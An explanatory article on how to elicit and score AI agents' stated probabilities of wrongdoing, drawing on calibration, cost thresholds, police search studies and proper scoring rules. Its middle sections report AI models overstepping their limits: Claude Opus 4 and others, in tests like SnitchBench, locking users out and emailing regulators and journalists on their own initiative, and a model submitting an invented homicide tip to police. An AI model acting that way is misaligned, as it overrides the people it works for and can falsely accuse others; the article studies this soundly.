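# Stated probabilities of wrongdoing from AI agents, and how to score them

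## What it means to put a probability on suspected wrongdoing

A stated probability of wrongdoing is a number from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100%, that an AI agent gives for the claim that someone has committed a particular wrong. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, reading files, calling software and sending messages. Businesses use such agents for bookkeeping and compliance checks, so the agents sometimes come across what looks like fraud. The record an agent leaves usually shows whether it flagged the matter, by reporting it, refusing to go on or passing it to a person, or finished the job without doing so.

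An agent reconciling a company's invoices with its contracts and bank statements might find eleven payments over nine months to a supplier with a bank account and a mailbox address. Nobody has filed a delivery note for any of them. The supplier may not exist, or it may be a one-woman consultancy that sells advice, which comes without delivery notes. The agent can flag the payments, or it can write "35% that these payments are fraudulent."

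Researchers already test agents on work much like this. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur et al., 2026) had language models build agents for business tasks. One agent had to check 60 supplier invoices against contracts and company policy, flag the anomalies and justify each decision, and its score depended largely on classifying the invoices correctly. *AuditCopilot* (Kadir, Macharla Vasu et al., 2025) asked models to label each bookkeeping entry 0 or 1, with 1 marking an anomaly, and to give a short explanation. Its simulated ledger had 5,000 entries, of which 50 were anomalous. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, labeled 516 entries 1, including all 50 anomalies. Mistral 8B, a small model from the French company Mistral, labeled 60 entries 1, including 48 anomalies. A 1 was therefore right about one time in ten from GPT-5-mini and four times in five from Mistral 8B, but an auditor looking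 at a single record would see the same digit from both.

### What the number refers to

The agent's 35% describes its evidence. It is how often payments that look like these, to someone who knows only what the agent knows, turn out to be fraud. It is not a property of the eleven payments themselves, which either were or were not fraudulent.

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) argues that nobody can measure the probability of something that happens only once. The world might be fully determined, so that every true probability is 0 or 1, and a model could still sensibly give numbers in between to express uncertainty. The paper compares a world where each day has a 50% chance of rain with one where God chose the rainy days at random before time began. The weather records would look the same in both.

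If a stated probability describes the evidence, it should change when the evidence changes. An agent that finds a signed delivery note in a forgotten folder might lower its probability of wrongdoing from 35% to 5%, but that would not make the earlier 35% a mistake. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked 15 language model set-ups for the probability of an everyday claim before and after adding one sentence of evidence. The stated probabilities moved by 16 to 29 points on average in the expected direction. In 13 of the set-ups, they moved less when the sentence began with "Someone said that". The experiment did not involve fraud, and its data show only the direction in which each sentence should move the probability, so it doesn't show whether the models moved by the right amount.

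"Payments that look like this" could refer to several groups. The agent could compare the supplier with all suppliers that lack delivery notes, all that use a mailbox address, or all whose invoices the same manager approved. Each group has its own rate of fraud, and a group that matches the supplier in every respect contains only that supplier. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Roth and colleagues do not solve it, but they show why it does not make the probabilities arbitrary. Suppose one agent tends to give 35% where another gives 80%. A single outcome cannot refute either estimate, but the fraud rate across a large group of such cases must count against at least one agent's estimates. Correcting those estimates and repeating the process soon produces two agents that agree on nearly every case, though possibly not on this one.

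A probability of wrongdoing needs a claim that somebody can settle. "Something is off with this supplier" is too vague. The examples in Roth and colleagues' paper specify a person, an event and a period, such as Bob's arrest for a violent crime in the next 18 months. A comparable claim about the invoices might read, "Between January and September, an employee caused the company to pay this supplier for work that the employee knew nobody had done, and the external auditor will confirm it by the end of next June." The right probability depends on the wording of the claim. A criminal conviction requires someone to investigate, prosecute and prove the case, so an agent could give 35% for fraud and 3% for a conviction without contradicting itself.

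The choice of who settles the claim also has drawbacks. *AuditFraudBench* (2026), which tests whether language models can detect fraud in company accounts, relies on enforcement releases from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Few cases meet this demanding standard, and they need a lot of checking by hand. Frauds that no regulator pursued have no release. If a test counted the companies involved as honest, it would penalize an agent that rightly suspected one of them.

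### Calibration, discrimination, base rate and overconfidence

An agent is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often wrongdoing is actually found in the cases it assessed. If, over a year, it gives each of 200 suppliers a 35% probability of fraud, about 70 of them should turn out to be fraudulent. Calibration is a property of the whole set of cases, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) stresses, so the 35% for one supplier can't be called calibrated or miscalibrated on its own.

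Calibration is also easy to achieve. Suppose 100 of 1,000 suspicious suppliers are fraudulent. An agent that gives every supplier a 10% probability of fraud is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help an investigator decide whose books to open. It lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to true cases than to false ones. A better agent might give 40% to 200 of the suppliers, of whom 80 are fraudulent, and 2.5% to the other 800, of whom 20 are. This agent is just as well calibrated, and an investigator with time for 200 files would know which to examine.

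The usual measure of discrimination, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. The agent that always says 10% scores 0.5, and the better agent scores 0.83. If the better agent had said 90% and 50% instead of 40% and 2.5%, its AUC would still be 0.83, because the AUC depends only on the ranking. Real models can also rank cases well while giving inaccurate probabilities. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, asked language models whether people in US census data earned more than 50,000 dollars. One version of Google's small Gemma 7B model had an AUC of 0.84, but its probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 61 percentage points on average.

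The base rate, which is the share of all cases in which wrongdoing is present, strongly affects any honest estimate. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) uses a test that flags 90% of true cases and 10% of false ones. If that test is applied to 10,000 suppliers with a base rate of 1%, it flags 90 of the 100 fraudulent suppliers and 990 of the 9,900 honest ones, so a flagged supplier has an 8.3% chance of being fraudulent. With a base rate of 10% the chance is 50%, and with 30% it is 79%. Kadir and colleagues' ledger shows the same effect. The rule-based tests that auditors ordinarily run flagged all 50 anomalies and 942 normal entries, so 95% of their alarms were false even though they correctly passed four in five normal entries.

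Language models can do this arithmetic. All six of Jhang's main model set-ups came close to the correct values when the prompt gave the figures in a structured form. Small models did worse when the same kind of problem was written as a story. Over four problems, GPT-4o mini missed by 11 points on average and Qwen3-8B by 30. An agent in an office has a harder problem, because nobody gives it a base rate. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, draws on 2,402 cases of fraud from 143 countries and territories. These cases can show how fraudsters behave, but because all of them are frauds, they can't be used to work out what share of odd-looking payments are innocent.

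A probability that is accurate at one base rate can be badly wrong at another. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved how a probability should change when only the base rate does. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the new base rate's odds and divided by the old base rate's odds. Suppose an agent correctly gives a 35% probability of fraud to a file from a test set in which half the files are fraudulent. For the same evidence, the probability should be 5.6% at a company where 10% of such files are fraudulent, and 0.5% where 1% are. The rule assumes that fraudulent files look the same in both places and that honest files do too, which will be only roughly true of real companies.

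Overconfidence means stating probabilities more extreme than the outcomes justify. For example, an agent is overconfident if it gives 100 suppliers a 95% probability of fraud and only 70 prove fraudulent, and gives another 100 a 5% probability and 20 do. *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges* (Ariely, Au and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes overconfidence from a general tendency to call things true, which makes probabilities too high across the whole scale. In an agent that looks for fraud, this tendency would be excessive suspicion. An overconfident agent should move its probabilities towards the middle, while an over-suspicious one should lower them all.

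### From a belief to a flag

Whether to flag at 35% depends on what the mistakes cost. Write p for the probability of fraud. If the agent flags, it risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. If it stays silent it risks a miss, with an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. Flagging is the cheaper choice when the first product is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

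$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

The right-hand side is the threshold. If a false accusation is 19 times as bad as a missed fraud, the threshold is 19/20, or 95%, and the agent should keep quiet if its probability of fraud is 35%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a missed fraud is four times as bad as a false accusation, the threshold is 20%, and the agent should flag the payments at 35%, even though by its own estimate they are probably honest.

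That last case is not irrational. Elkan makes the same point with credit cards, where a bank can be right to refuse a large payment that is most likely legitimate. The formula above assumes that correct decisions bring no gain or loss. Elkan's general version drops that assumption and counts how much worse each mistake is than the right decision. In the card example, refusing a payment gains the bank 20 dollars if the payment was fraudulent and loses 20 if it was legitimate. Approving it loses the whole sum if it was fraudulent and earns 2% if it was legitimate. For a payment of 1,000 dollars, a wrongful refusal therefore leaves the bank 40 dollars worse off than approval, and a wrongful approval leaves it 1,020 dollars worse off than refusal. The bank should refuse the payment if the probability of fraud is above 40/1,060, just under 4%. For a payment of 100 dollars, the threshold is about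 15%.

The same belief can support different actions. At 35%, it is reasonable to ask the purchasing manager for a delivery note, because a needless question does little harm. Calling the police by mistake would do much more, so it requires a higher probability. Whether an agent raises a flag depends on both its belief and how it weighs these harms. Someone who sees only that the agent stayed silent cannot tell whether it misread the invoices or read them well but was very reluctant to accuse anyone. If the agent states a probability, evaluators can use a scoring rule to grade its reading of the evidence separately, and the company, rather than the agent, can decide what probability justifies acting.

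The threshold is reliable only if the agent's probabilities are accurate. The overconfident agent described earlier is right only 70% of the time when it states 95%. If a company counts a miss as a loss of 1 and a false accusation as a loss of 19, then for each supplier the agent flags at 95%, the expected loss is 0.3 × 19, or 5.7, from accusing and 0.7 from staying silent. The company believes the two losses are equal, when the loss from accusing is about eight times as large.

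### Confidence in an answer and the probability of an event

Most research on language models and probability concerns how sure a model is of its own answers, rather than how likely it is that someone has done wrong. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) defines a confidence score as the estimated probability that a given answer is correct for a given question. When the question is whether wrongdoing occurred, yes or no, each probability can be calculated from the other. For example, an agent that answers "no, this is not fraud" with 65% confidence has in effect put a 35% probability on fraud. But an agent may also be 99% confident that it has matched every invoice to the right bank transfer, and a reader can't infer from that figure whether the supplier exists.

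The scales also differ. Ariely and colleagues describe two kinds of task in the psychology of judgment. In one, people choose between two answers and rate their confidence from 50% to 100%. They are overconfident if their confidence exceeds their accuracy, for example if they are 90% confident but get 75% of answers right. In the other, people put a probability from 0% to 100% on a statement, and overconfidence means that high probabilities are too high and low ones too low. The low end matters a great deal in fraud work, where most suppliers are presumably honest and most probabilities should therefore be small.

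A deeper reason for caution is that uncertainty about wrongdoing can come from the evidence as well as from the model. An exam question has an answer key, so a model that is good at the subject should be nearly certain, and any doubt reflects a gap in the model. With the invoices, two suppliers can leave identical records even though one is a fraud, so even a perfect reader of the file could not be certain. Cruz and colleagues built their census test around this contrast. Even the best possible predictor of a stranger's income from a few facts would often give low-confidence answers, and they argue that tests with answer keys cannot show whether a model can do that. A model could be well calibrated on exam questions because it is correct and highly confident nearly all the time, and then be just as confident about a file that contains little evidence.

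Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, found that people give more extreme probabilities when they see a matter as knowable than when they see it as random. They cite earlier work in which people were more overconfident about trivia than about coming basketball games. Even the way a question is presented can have this effect. Basketball fans gave the Chicago Bulls a 72% chance of beating the Detroit Pistons on 21 March when the question mentioned only that game, and 63% when it listed the game with two others between the same teams. Whether a past fraud occurred is knowable in principle, like the answer to a trivia question, but the evidence in the file often leaves it as uncertain as the result of a coming game. Only tests on language models can show whether they share the human pattern.

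Practice may also affect calibration. Ariely and colleagues note that US weather forecasters, who routinely state probabilities of rain, are close to calibrated. Forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, but an agent that states a 35% probability of wrongdoing by a supplier may wait years to find out whether there was any, and it never will if nobody investigates the payments.

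## Tests that count how often AI agents report wrongdoing

Since 2025, testers have placed AI agents inside fictional companies, shown them documents that describe a crime, and counted how often the agents reported it to someone outside the company. The testers do not ask the agents for the probability that a crime took place, so nobody can check whether the agents' suspicions are calibrated.

### Claude Opus 4 and the drug trial

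In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a document on how its staff had tested the model. In some tests they put the model in scenarios where its users were doing something egregiously wrong, gave it a command line, and wrote something like "take initiative" or "act boldly" in its instructions. The model frequently took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems and sending bulk emails to journalists and law enforcement.

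In one of these cases, which Anthropic published, Opus 4 was working as an information management assistant at a simulated pharmaceutical company. Its instructions were to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even against routine procedures. A simulated user asked it a simple question that had little to do with any fraud. In one long turn, before the user could step in, the model investigated and emailed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the inspector general of the health department, copying ProPublica, a news organization, and a whistleblower address at the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to the email, executives planned to report 87 serious adverse events from a drug trial when the true number was 142, and to destroy the original data on 14 November. The model offered an internal memo and the minutes of a board meeting as evidence.

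The email gives many figures about the trial but no figure for how sure the model was. An FDA official could not tell from it whether the model put the chance of fraud at 60% or 99.9%, or whether the model had considered that the files might be incomplete. Anthropic itself wrote that such whistleblowing is "perhaps appropriate in principle" but could misfire if users give an agent incomplete or misleading information and prompt it to take initiative.

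*Uh-Oh*, a commentary on corporate compliance from Radical Compliance, asks why the model did not try the company's internal hotline first. Perhaps the testers never gave it one, or it had concluded that it couldn't trust management. The email fits both explanations. The article also asks whether a compliance officer should treat such a message like a report from an employee or like an alert from fraud-monitoring software. An officer who treats it as an alert will want to know how often similar alerts are correct.

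Anthropic's card also compares models. Its researchers built auditor agents from Claude, which ran test conversations with a model and invented instructions and fictional tools for it as they went. A classifier then searched 414 transcripts of these audits for surprising high-impact actions that nobody had directly prompted. It found 58 cases for Claude Opus 4, 45 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 42 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 36 for Claude Sonnet 4. The counts include any drastic act, not just whistleblowing, and give each act the same weight, although Anthropic noted that the examples from Opus 4 often involved more extreme measures.

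### SnitchBench

The software developer Theo Browne built SnitchBench to test whether other companies' models would do the same thing. In *How often do LLMs snitch?*, Willison (2025) described the test, ran part of it and then rebuilt it with his own software.

The model under test plays an internal logging and auditing tool at a fictional drug company, Veridian Healthcare. It has one tool for writing logs and another for sending email. Browne tells the model that nobody will monitor its outputs and that people will read only the logs. The bold version of the instructions also repeats the "act boldly" passage from Anthropic's test word for word. The model then receives incriminating documents about a drug trial, one after another. A second model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads the record and decides whether the first one tried to contact a government agency or the media. Emails to a .gov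 address and commands that submit a tip through a government website count, but emails to the company's own compliance or legal department and warnings to the user do not.

With the bold instructions and both tools, the models contacted the government 77.8% of the time on average and the media 18.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 mini contacted the government in every run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 80% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro just under 75%, Qwen 3 32B about 45%, and o4-mini just over 25%. Opus 4 contacted the media in 80% of runs and Sonnet 4 in 50%, while most of the others rarely or never did. Two months later, Neowin's *Grok 4 will always snitch on you and email the feds* reported Browne's result for xAI's newer model, Grok 4, which always contacted the authorities.

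These rates are a poor measure of suspicion because the documents, as Willison put it, clearly describe illegal activity. When he gave them to o4-mini, it wrote to the company's chief compliance officer and general counsel, called the conduct deliberate misrepresentation to the FDA, and recommended voluntary disclosure to regulators. Under SnitchBench's rules, that run does not count as a report. The gap between 25% for o4-mini and 100% for Opus 4 therefore probably reflects whom each model will write to more than how each assessed the evidence.

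The judge's question also does not cover whether a report is accurate. In Willison's runs, Opus 4 and o4-mini read the same four documents. Opus 4 reported more than 102 serious adverse events and at least 12 deaths to the FDA, while o4-mini reported 85 events and 7 deaths to the company's lawyers.

Willison considered the exercise "play-acting" and attributed the results to the instructions to act boldly. Anthropic likewise wrote that it had seen whistleblowing from Opus 4 only in tests with broad tool access and special instructions to take initiative. An instruction to act boldly adds no evidence that a crime took place. If it leads to more reports, the most likely reason is that the model acts at a lower probability of wrongdoing. The instruction might also make the model more suspicious, and counting reports can't distinguish the two effects.

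### Later system cards

*AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay on whether AI companies should let their models report misconduct, quotes what Anthropic wrote about whistleblowing several models later, in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic had observed whistleblowing only where testers placed the model in an organization that was deliberately concealing serious harm, but it still called the behavior unintended. It advised against giving these models powerful tools in settings where they might see information "that a reasonable person could read as evidence" of serious institutional wrongdoing. The quoted passage describes the circumstances in which the model reports wrongdoing but gives no rate.

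For newer models, the published summaries are broader still. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports "no new concerning alignment properties". The card for Claude Sonnet 5 lists "self-initiated risky behavior" among the measures that had improved since Sonnet 4.6, but that improvement could reflect better judgment or only more reluctance to act. Individual case studies are similarly ambiguous. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe experiments in which leading models assisted fraud or coached whistleblowers. A model could have done either while holding any of a wide range of beliefs about whether a crime had occurred.

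### What a flag reveals

If an agent flags whenever its probability of wrongdoing, p, is above some threshold, t, then a flag shows only that p was above t. That is very little information if nobody knows t. Suppose three agents each examine the same 500 suppliers, of whom 197 are fraudulent. The bold agent flags above 50%, and the cautious agent flags above 95%. The hedging agent also flags above 50%, but its probabilities always stay near 50%.

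| Suppliers | Fraudulent | Bold agent | Cautious agent | Hedging agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97 | 97%, flags | 97%, flags | 55%, flags |
| 100 | 70 | 70%, flags | 70%, silent | 55%, flags |
| 300 | 30 | 10%, silent | 10%, silent | 45%, silent |

The bold agent and the cautious agent have the same, perfectly calibrated beliefs, but the bold agent flags 200 suppliers and the cautious agent flags 100. A test that counts flags would therefore make the bold agent look twice as suspicious of the suppliers as the cautious agent.

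The bold agent and the hedging agent flag the same 200 suppliers, so a record of flags can't distinguish them, even though their beliefs differ widely. Of the suppliers to which the hedging agent gives a 55% probability of fraud, more than 83% are fraudulent, and of those to which it gives 45%, only 10% are. A company that asked this agent for a probability would therefore get poor advice.

Checking the flags against the truth does not help much. Of the bold agent's 200 flags, 167 (83.5%) are correct. The hedging agent's flags are just as accurate, even though it never gave any supplier a probability of fraud above 55%. The cautious agent knows no more than the bold agent, but 97% of its flags are correct because it doesn't flag the 100 suppliers in the middle row, 70 of whom are defrauding the company.

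The problem does not depend on these figures. If an agent's probabilities and threshold are all halved, it will flag the same cases as before. For example, an agent that gave a supplier a 90% probability of wrongdoing and had a threshold of 60% would now give the supplier 45% and have a threshold of 30%. The two versions have identical records, even though they cannot both be calibrated. The same is true of any other change that keeps the probabilities in the same order and moves the threshold along with them.

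Flags still provide some information. Once the truth is known, a tester can calculate that the bold agent caught 167 of the 197 frauds and accused 33 of the 303 honest suppliers. These counts are evidence of its discrimination at that one threshold. A tester who assumed the agent was calibrated, without measuring it, could also use the share of correct flags to infer an upper limit on the threshold. Flags that all come from probabilities above 90% should be right more than 90% of the time, so the bold agent's 83.5% would rule out a threshold that high.

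### Searches and stops by police

Researchers who study the police have faced this problem for decades. When an officer stops a car, the records show whether she searched it and, if so, whether she found contraband, but not how likely she thought she was to find any.

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, a way to detect bias from such records. If searches of black drivers turn up contraband less often than searches of white drivers, officers seem to require less evidence before searching black drivers. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example in which the test gives the wrong answer. Suppose every white driver has either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, every black driver has either a 1% or a 50% chance, and officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. Their searches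 of white drivers succeed 75% of the time and their searches of black drivers 50% of the time. The outcome test indicates bias against black drivers, although the officers used the same threshold for everyone.

The success rate, or hit rate, is an average over everyone the officers search, but the threshold concerns only drivers who are barely suspicious enough to search. Most of the drivers they search are more suspicious than that, and how much more can differ between groups. Economists call this "infra-marginality".

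Search rates and hit rates together are still not enough to tell which group officers treat more harshly. Simoiu and colleagues construct two imaginary situations. In both, officers search 71% of red drivers, with a hit rate of 39%, and 64% of blue drivers, with a hit rate of 44%. The threshold for searching red drivers is also 30% in both, but the threshold for blue drivers is 35% in the first and 25% in the second, so officers are harder on red drivers in the first and on blue drivers in the second.

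Something like this seems to have happened in Raleigh, North Carolina. Simoiu and colleagues analyzed 4.5 million traffic stops made by the state's 100 largest local police departments, including Raleigh's, between 2009 and 2014. Raleigh's officers searched 4% of the black drivers they stopped and 2% of the white drivers, and found contraband in 16% of the searches of black drivers and 13% of the searches of white drivers. The outcome test therefore indicated bias against white drivers. The researchers' method estimated a search threshold of 6% for black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which suggests bias against black drivers. They suggest that black drivers may more often have had contraband in plain view. Such searches succeed about half the time, and a few of them can raise the hit rate of a group that officers otherwise search on little evidence.

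For each group in each department, the records contain two numbers, the search rate and the hit rate. The model that produced these thresholds needs three: the threshold, the average probability of contraband, and how widely the probabilities vary between drivers. Simoiu and colleagues made up for the missing number with assumptions about the shape of the probabilities and how they differ between departments. They acknowledge that it is hard to know for sure which test better describes Raleigh. They also assume that officers are calibrated, so that when an officer puts the chance of contraband at 20%, she finds it 20% of the time. They point out that an officer's errors of judgment can be redescribed as changes in her threshold, which is the same difficulty that arises with flags.

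A study of police stops in New York shows what a graded measure adds. The city's police stopped and questioned pedestrians millions of times in the decade before 2013, often because they suspected someone of carrying an illegal weapon. In *Precinct or Prejudice?*, Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) fitted a statistical model to officers' records of about 300,000 of these weapon stops from 2009 and 2010, including the place, the time and the reason for suspicion. They then used the model to estimate the probability of finding a weapon in each of 288,158 stops from the next two years. The estimates were well calibrated and had an AUC of 0.83.

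Officers found a weapon, usually a knife, in 3% of those later stops. The estimated probabilities show how much the stops differed, which a simple count does not. In 43% of the stops, the estimated chance of finding a weapon was below 1%, while the 6% of stops with the highest estimated chance produced half of all the weapons. A department that wanted to stop fewer innocent people could use these estimates to decide which stops to give up and to predict about how many weapons it would miss.

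An analysis for the court in a lawsuit over the same policy had used a yes-or-no measure. It classed each combination of reasons on the police form as sufficient or insufficient. For example, "furtive movements" was insufficient alone but sufficient together with "high crime area". By this measure, 5% of all stops were unjustified, though the judge thought the true number was considerably higher. The figures are not directly comparable, because the court's analysis included stops for other crimes. Courts have never set the probability that amounts to "reasonable suspicion", but a reader who has the probabilities can choose a threshold, such as 1% or 5%, and count the stops that fall below it.

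Goel and colleagues' probabilities come from their model, not from the officers. Of the black people whom officers stopped, 2.5% had a weapon, while white people in the same circumstances would have had one 3.8% of the time. Officers may have overestimated the chance that a black person was armed, or they may have judged it correctly and stopped black people at a lower probability. Goel and colleagues write that their analysis cannot separate these explanations. That would have required asking officers for their own estimates at the time, which is hard to do during a street stop but would be easy with an AI agent.

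Such records also lack outcomes for cases that nobody investigated. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024), which also models the probability of a weapon in New York, uses only cases in which officers frisked the person, because otherwise it is unknown whether the person had a weapon. Similarly, a company that investigates only the suppliers its agent flags will learn how often the flags were right, but nothing about the suppliers the agent didn't flag.

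### When the threshold is known in advance

A flag is more informative if the tester tells the agent the confidence threshold for raising it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes something similar for ordinary question answering. It argues that language models guess when unsure partly because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing always has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. The paper proposes instructions that tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points.

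The same rule would work for flags. If p is the agent's probability of wrongdoing, its expected score from flagging is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from flagging is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below it, so an agent that maximizes its expected score will flag exactly when its probability exceeds the announced threshold. A false accusation loses 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75%, 9 at 90%, and 19 at 95%. The 95% threshold matches the company that considers a false accusation 19 times as bad as a missed fraud.

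The bold and cautious agents would now have to use the same threshold, and since they hold the same beliefs, they would flag the same suppliers. The tester could also compare the results with the instruction. If an agent is told to flag only above 90% and just 70% of its flags turn out to be right, it is either overconfident in that range or ignoring the instruction.

However, an agent can pass that check while flagging suppliers it is much less than 90% sure about. Suppose it flags 80 suppliers that are certainly fraudulent and 20 more to which it gives only a 60% chance of fraud. About 92 of the 100 flags will be right, which seems to meet the 90% target. But the eight false accusations lose it 72 points, so it scores 20, when it would have scored 80 by flagging only the certain cases. Neither the percentage nor the score shows whether an agent that flagged a supplier was 91% or 99.9% sure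 of fraud, or whether an agent that stayed silent thought fraud was 5% or 85% likely.

Asking again at other thresholds narrows the range. An agent that flags a supplier at a 70% threshold but not at 80% presumably puts the probability of wrongdoing between the two. Kalai and colleagues use the term "behavioral calibration" for a model that, at every threshold, answers when its confidence is high enough and abstains when it isn't. They propose auditing this by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds. They prefer this to asking for a number partly because numbers can sound odd, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th." That objection seems weak for an agent that has to assess a supplier, and asking for the probability directly takes less work than repeating the question at every threshold.

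An announced threshold is useful only if the model follows it, and it has been hard to train models to do this. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier attempt by other researchers to train a model on randomly chosen targets with these same penalties. That model made mistakes at nearly the same rate whatever target the prompt named.

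He and colleagues trace the failure to how the training method scales rewards. It samples a group of answers to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If six answers are right and two are wrong, each right answer ends up with 0.58 and each wrong one with −1.73, whether the penalty for a mistake is 1 point or 9. The size of the penalty could make a difference only in groups that also contained an "I don't know", and such groups were rare. The researchers therefore dropped the division. They also scaled down the rewards for high targets, because the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 100% and would otherwise dominate the training.

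With these changes, a small Qwen model did respond to the target. When the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions it declined to answer rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. That is a clear improvement, but a model told to answer only when it is more than 90% confident should be right at least 90% of the time. The questions covered mathematics, science and general knowledge, so they tested the model's confidence in its own answers. They did not test whether a model would follow a target for suspicions about other people.

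### A proposal to let AI agents blow the whistle

*AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that AI companies should give the models they use internally a channel for reporting misconduct and train them to use it. According to the essay, as AI systems take over research, human employees may no longer see enough detail to notice a theft or a breach of safety rules. Under the essay's draft instructions, a model deciding whether to investigate and report should consider "the probability and severity of potential misconduct", whether it lacks context that only a human employee has, whether it can investigate without tipping off the wrongdoer, and how much time the investigation would take from its main task.

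The cost-based threshold also requires a probability and a severity, but the draft never asks the model to write the probability down. In one of the essay's examples, a model notices that someone has changed a safety test to skip three cases, with the note "remove flaky tests". The change might be sabotage. The model investigates and finds that two senior engineers approved it, that a ticket describes the unreliable tests, and that better versions have replaced them. It files no report, but leaves a note of its investigation in case the user asks. Its probability of sabotage must have risen and then fallen. If it had written down both values, a reviewer with many such notes could learn whether its initial probabilities tend to be too high.

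The essay gives reasons to want this, warning that AI systems "might have less context and worse calibration than human employees" and could produce enough false positives to drown out legitimate reports. It calls for evaluations of how reliable AI whistleblowing is, and raises the question of whether anyone can define a ground truth for "appropriate whistleblowing". That would be difficult, because people disagree about how much harm a false accusation does. An investigation can often settle the narrower question of whether someone sabotaged the test, which is enough to score a stated probability.

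False reports can also come from a model that suspects nobody. In October 2026, Philadelphia's police disclosed that an Anthropic model had submitted an invented tip about an unsolved homicide through a public website (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to police website*, 2026). The tip, dated 18 July, purported to come from someone who might know something about the case. The police's system marked it as spam, and investigators never received it. Anthropic told the police that an automated testing process was responsible and that the company had stopped the process. Nothing in the police's account suggests that the model had any evidence about the killing, but a test that counts messages to the authorities would have counted the tip as a report.

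## How proper scoring rules grade a stated suspicion

Weather forecasters had to grade stated probabilities long before AI agents existed. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950), of the US Weather Bureau, complained that the usual grading systems tempted forecasters to hedge, meaning to forecast whatever would earn a good grade instead of what they thought would happen. He proposed a score that gives forecasters nothing to gain from hedging.

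To calculate it, code the outcome y as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Then subtract y from the stated probability q, square the difference, and average over all N forecasts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i-y_i)^2$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Brier also added the squared error for "no rain", so his scores are twice as large. An agent that gives a supplier a 35% probability of fraud scores 0.42 if the supplier is fraudulent and 0.12 if the supplier is honest.

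The main alternative is the log score, which equals −ln q if the event happened and −ln(1 − q) if it did not. Lower is again better. The same 35% scores 1.05 if the supplier is fraudulent and 0.43 if it is honest. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2004) credit the log score to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good.

### Why honesty gives the best expected score

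Gneiting and Raftery call a scoring rule proper if no report gives a forecaster a better expected score than her true belief, and strictly proper if every other report gives her a worse one.

The Brier score passes this test. Suppose an agent believes that the probability of fraud is p but reports q. By its own lights, its error will be (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p. Its expected score is therefore

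$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2 \;=\; p-2pq+q^2 \;=\; p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

The agent's report doesn't affect the first term, p(1 − p). The second term is the squared distance between report and belief, which is zero only if the agent reports what it believes. An agent that believes 35% but reports 60%, perhaps to get somebody's attention, adds 0.0625 to its expected score.

The log score is strictly proper too. Its expected value is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives q = p as the only minimum.

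Squaring may look like a needless complication, since the plain distance between the probability and the outcome is easier to explain. But that distance, the absolute error, is not proper. Its expected value is

$$p(1-q)+(1-p)q \;=\; p+(1-2p)\,q$$

The expected error is a straight line in q. If p is below 50%, the line slopes upward, so the best report is 0%. If p is above 50%, it slopes downward, so the best report is 100%. An agent that believes 35% expects an error of 0.455 if it reports 35%, but only 0.35 if it reports 0%.

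The effect is severe when wrongdoing is rare. If 20 of 1,000 files contain wrongdoing, an agent that writes 2% on every file has a mean absolute error of 0.039. An agent that writes 0% on every file scores 0.020, so it looks twice as good, even though it ruled out wrongdoing in the 20 files that contain it. The Brier score ranks the two agents correctly, but only narrowly, with 0.0196 for the first and 0.0200 for the second. Brier wrote that a forecaster would be "fooling nobody but himself" if he put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

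This assumes that the agent cares only about its score. If people also use its stated probability to decide whether to investigate, the agent may have other reasons to state a higher or lower probability than it believes.

### Two agents and 1,000 files

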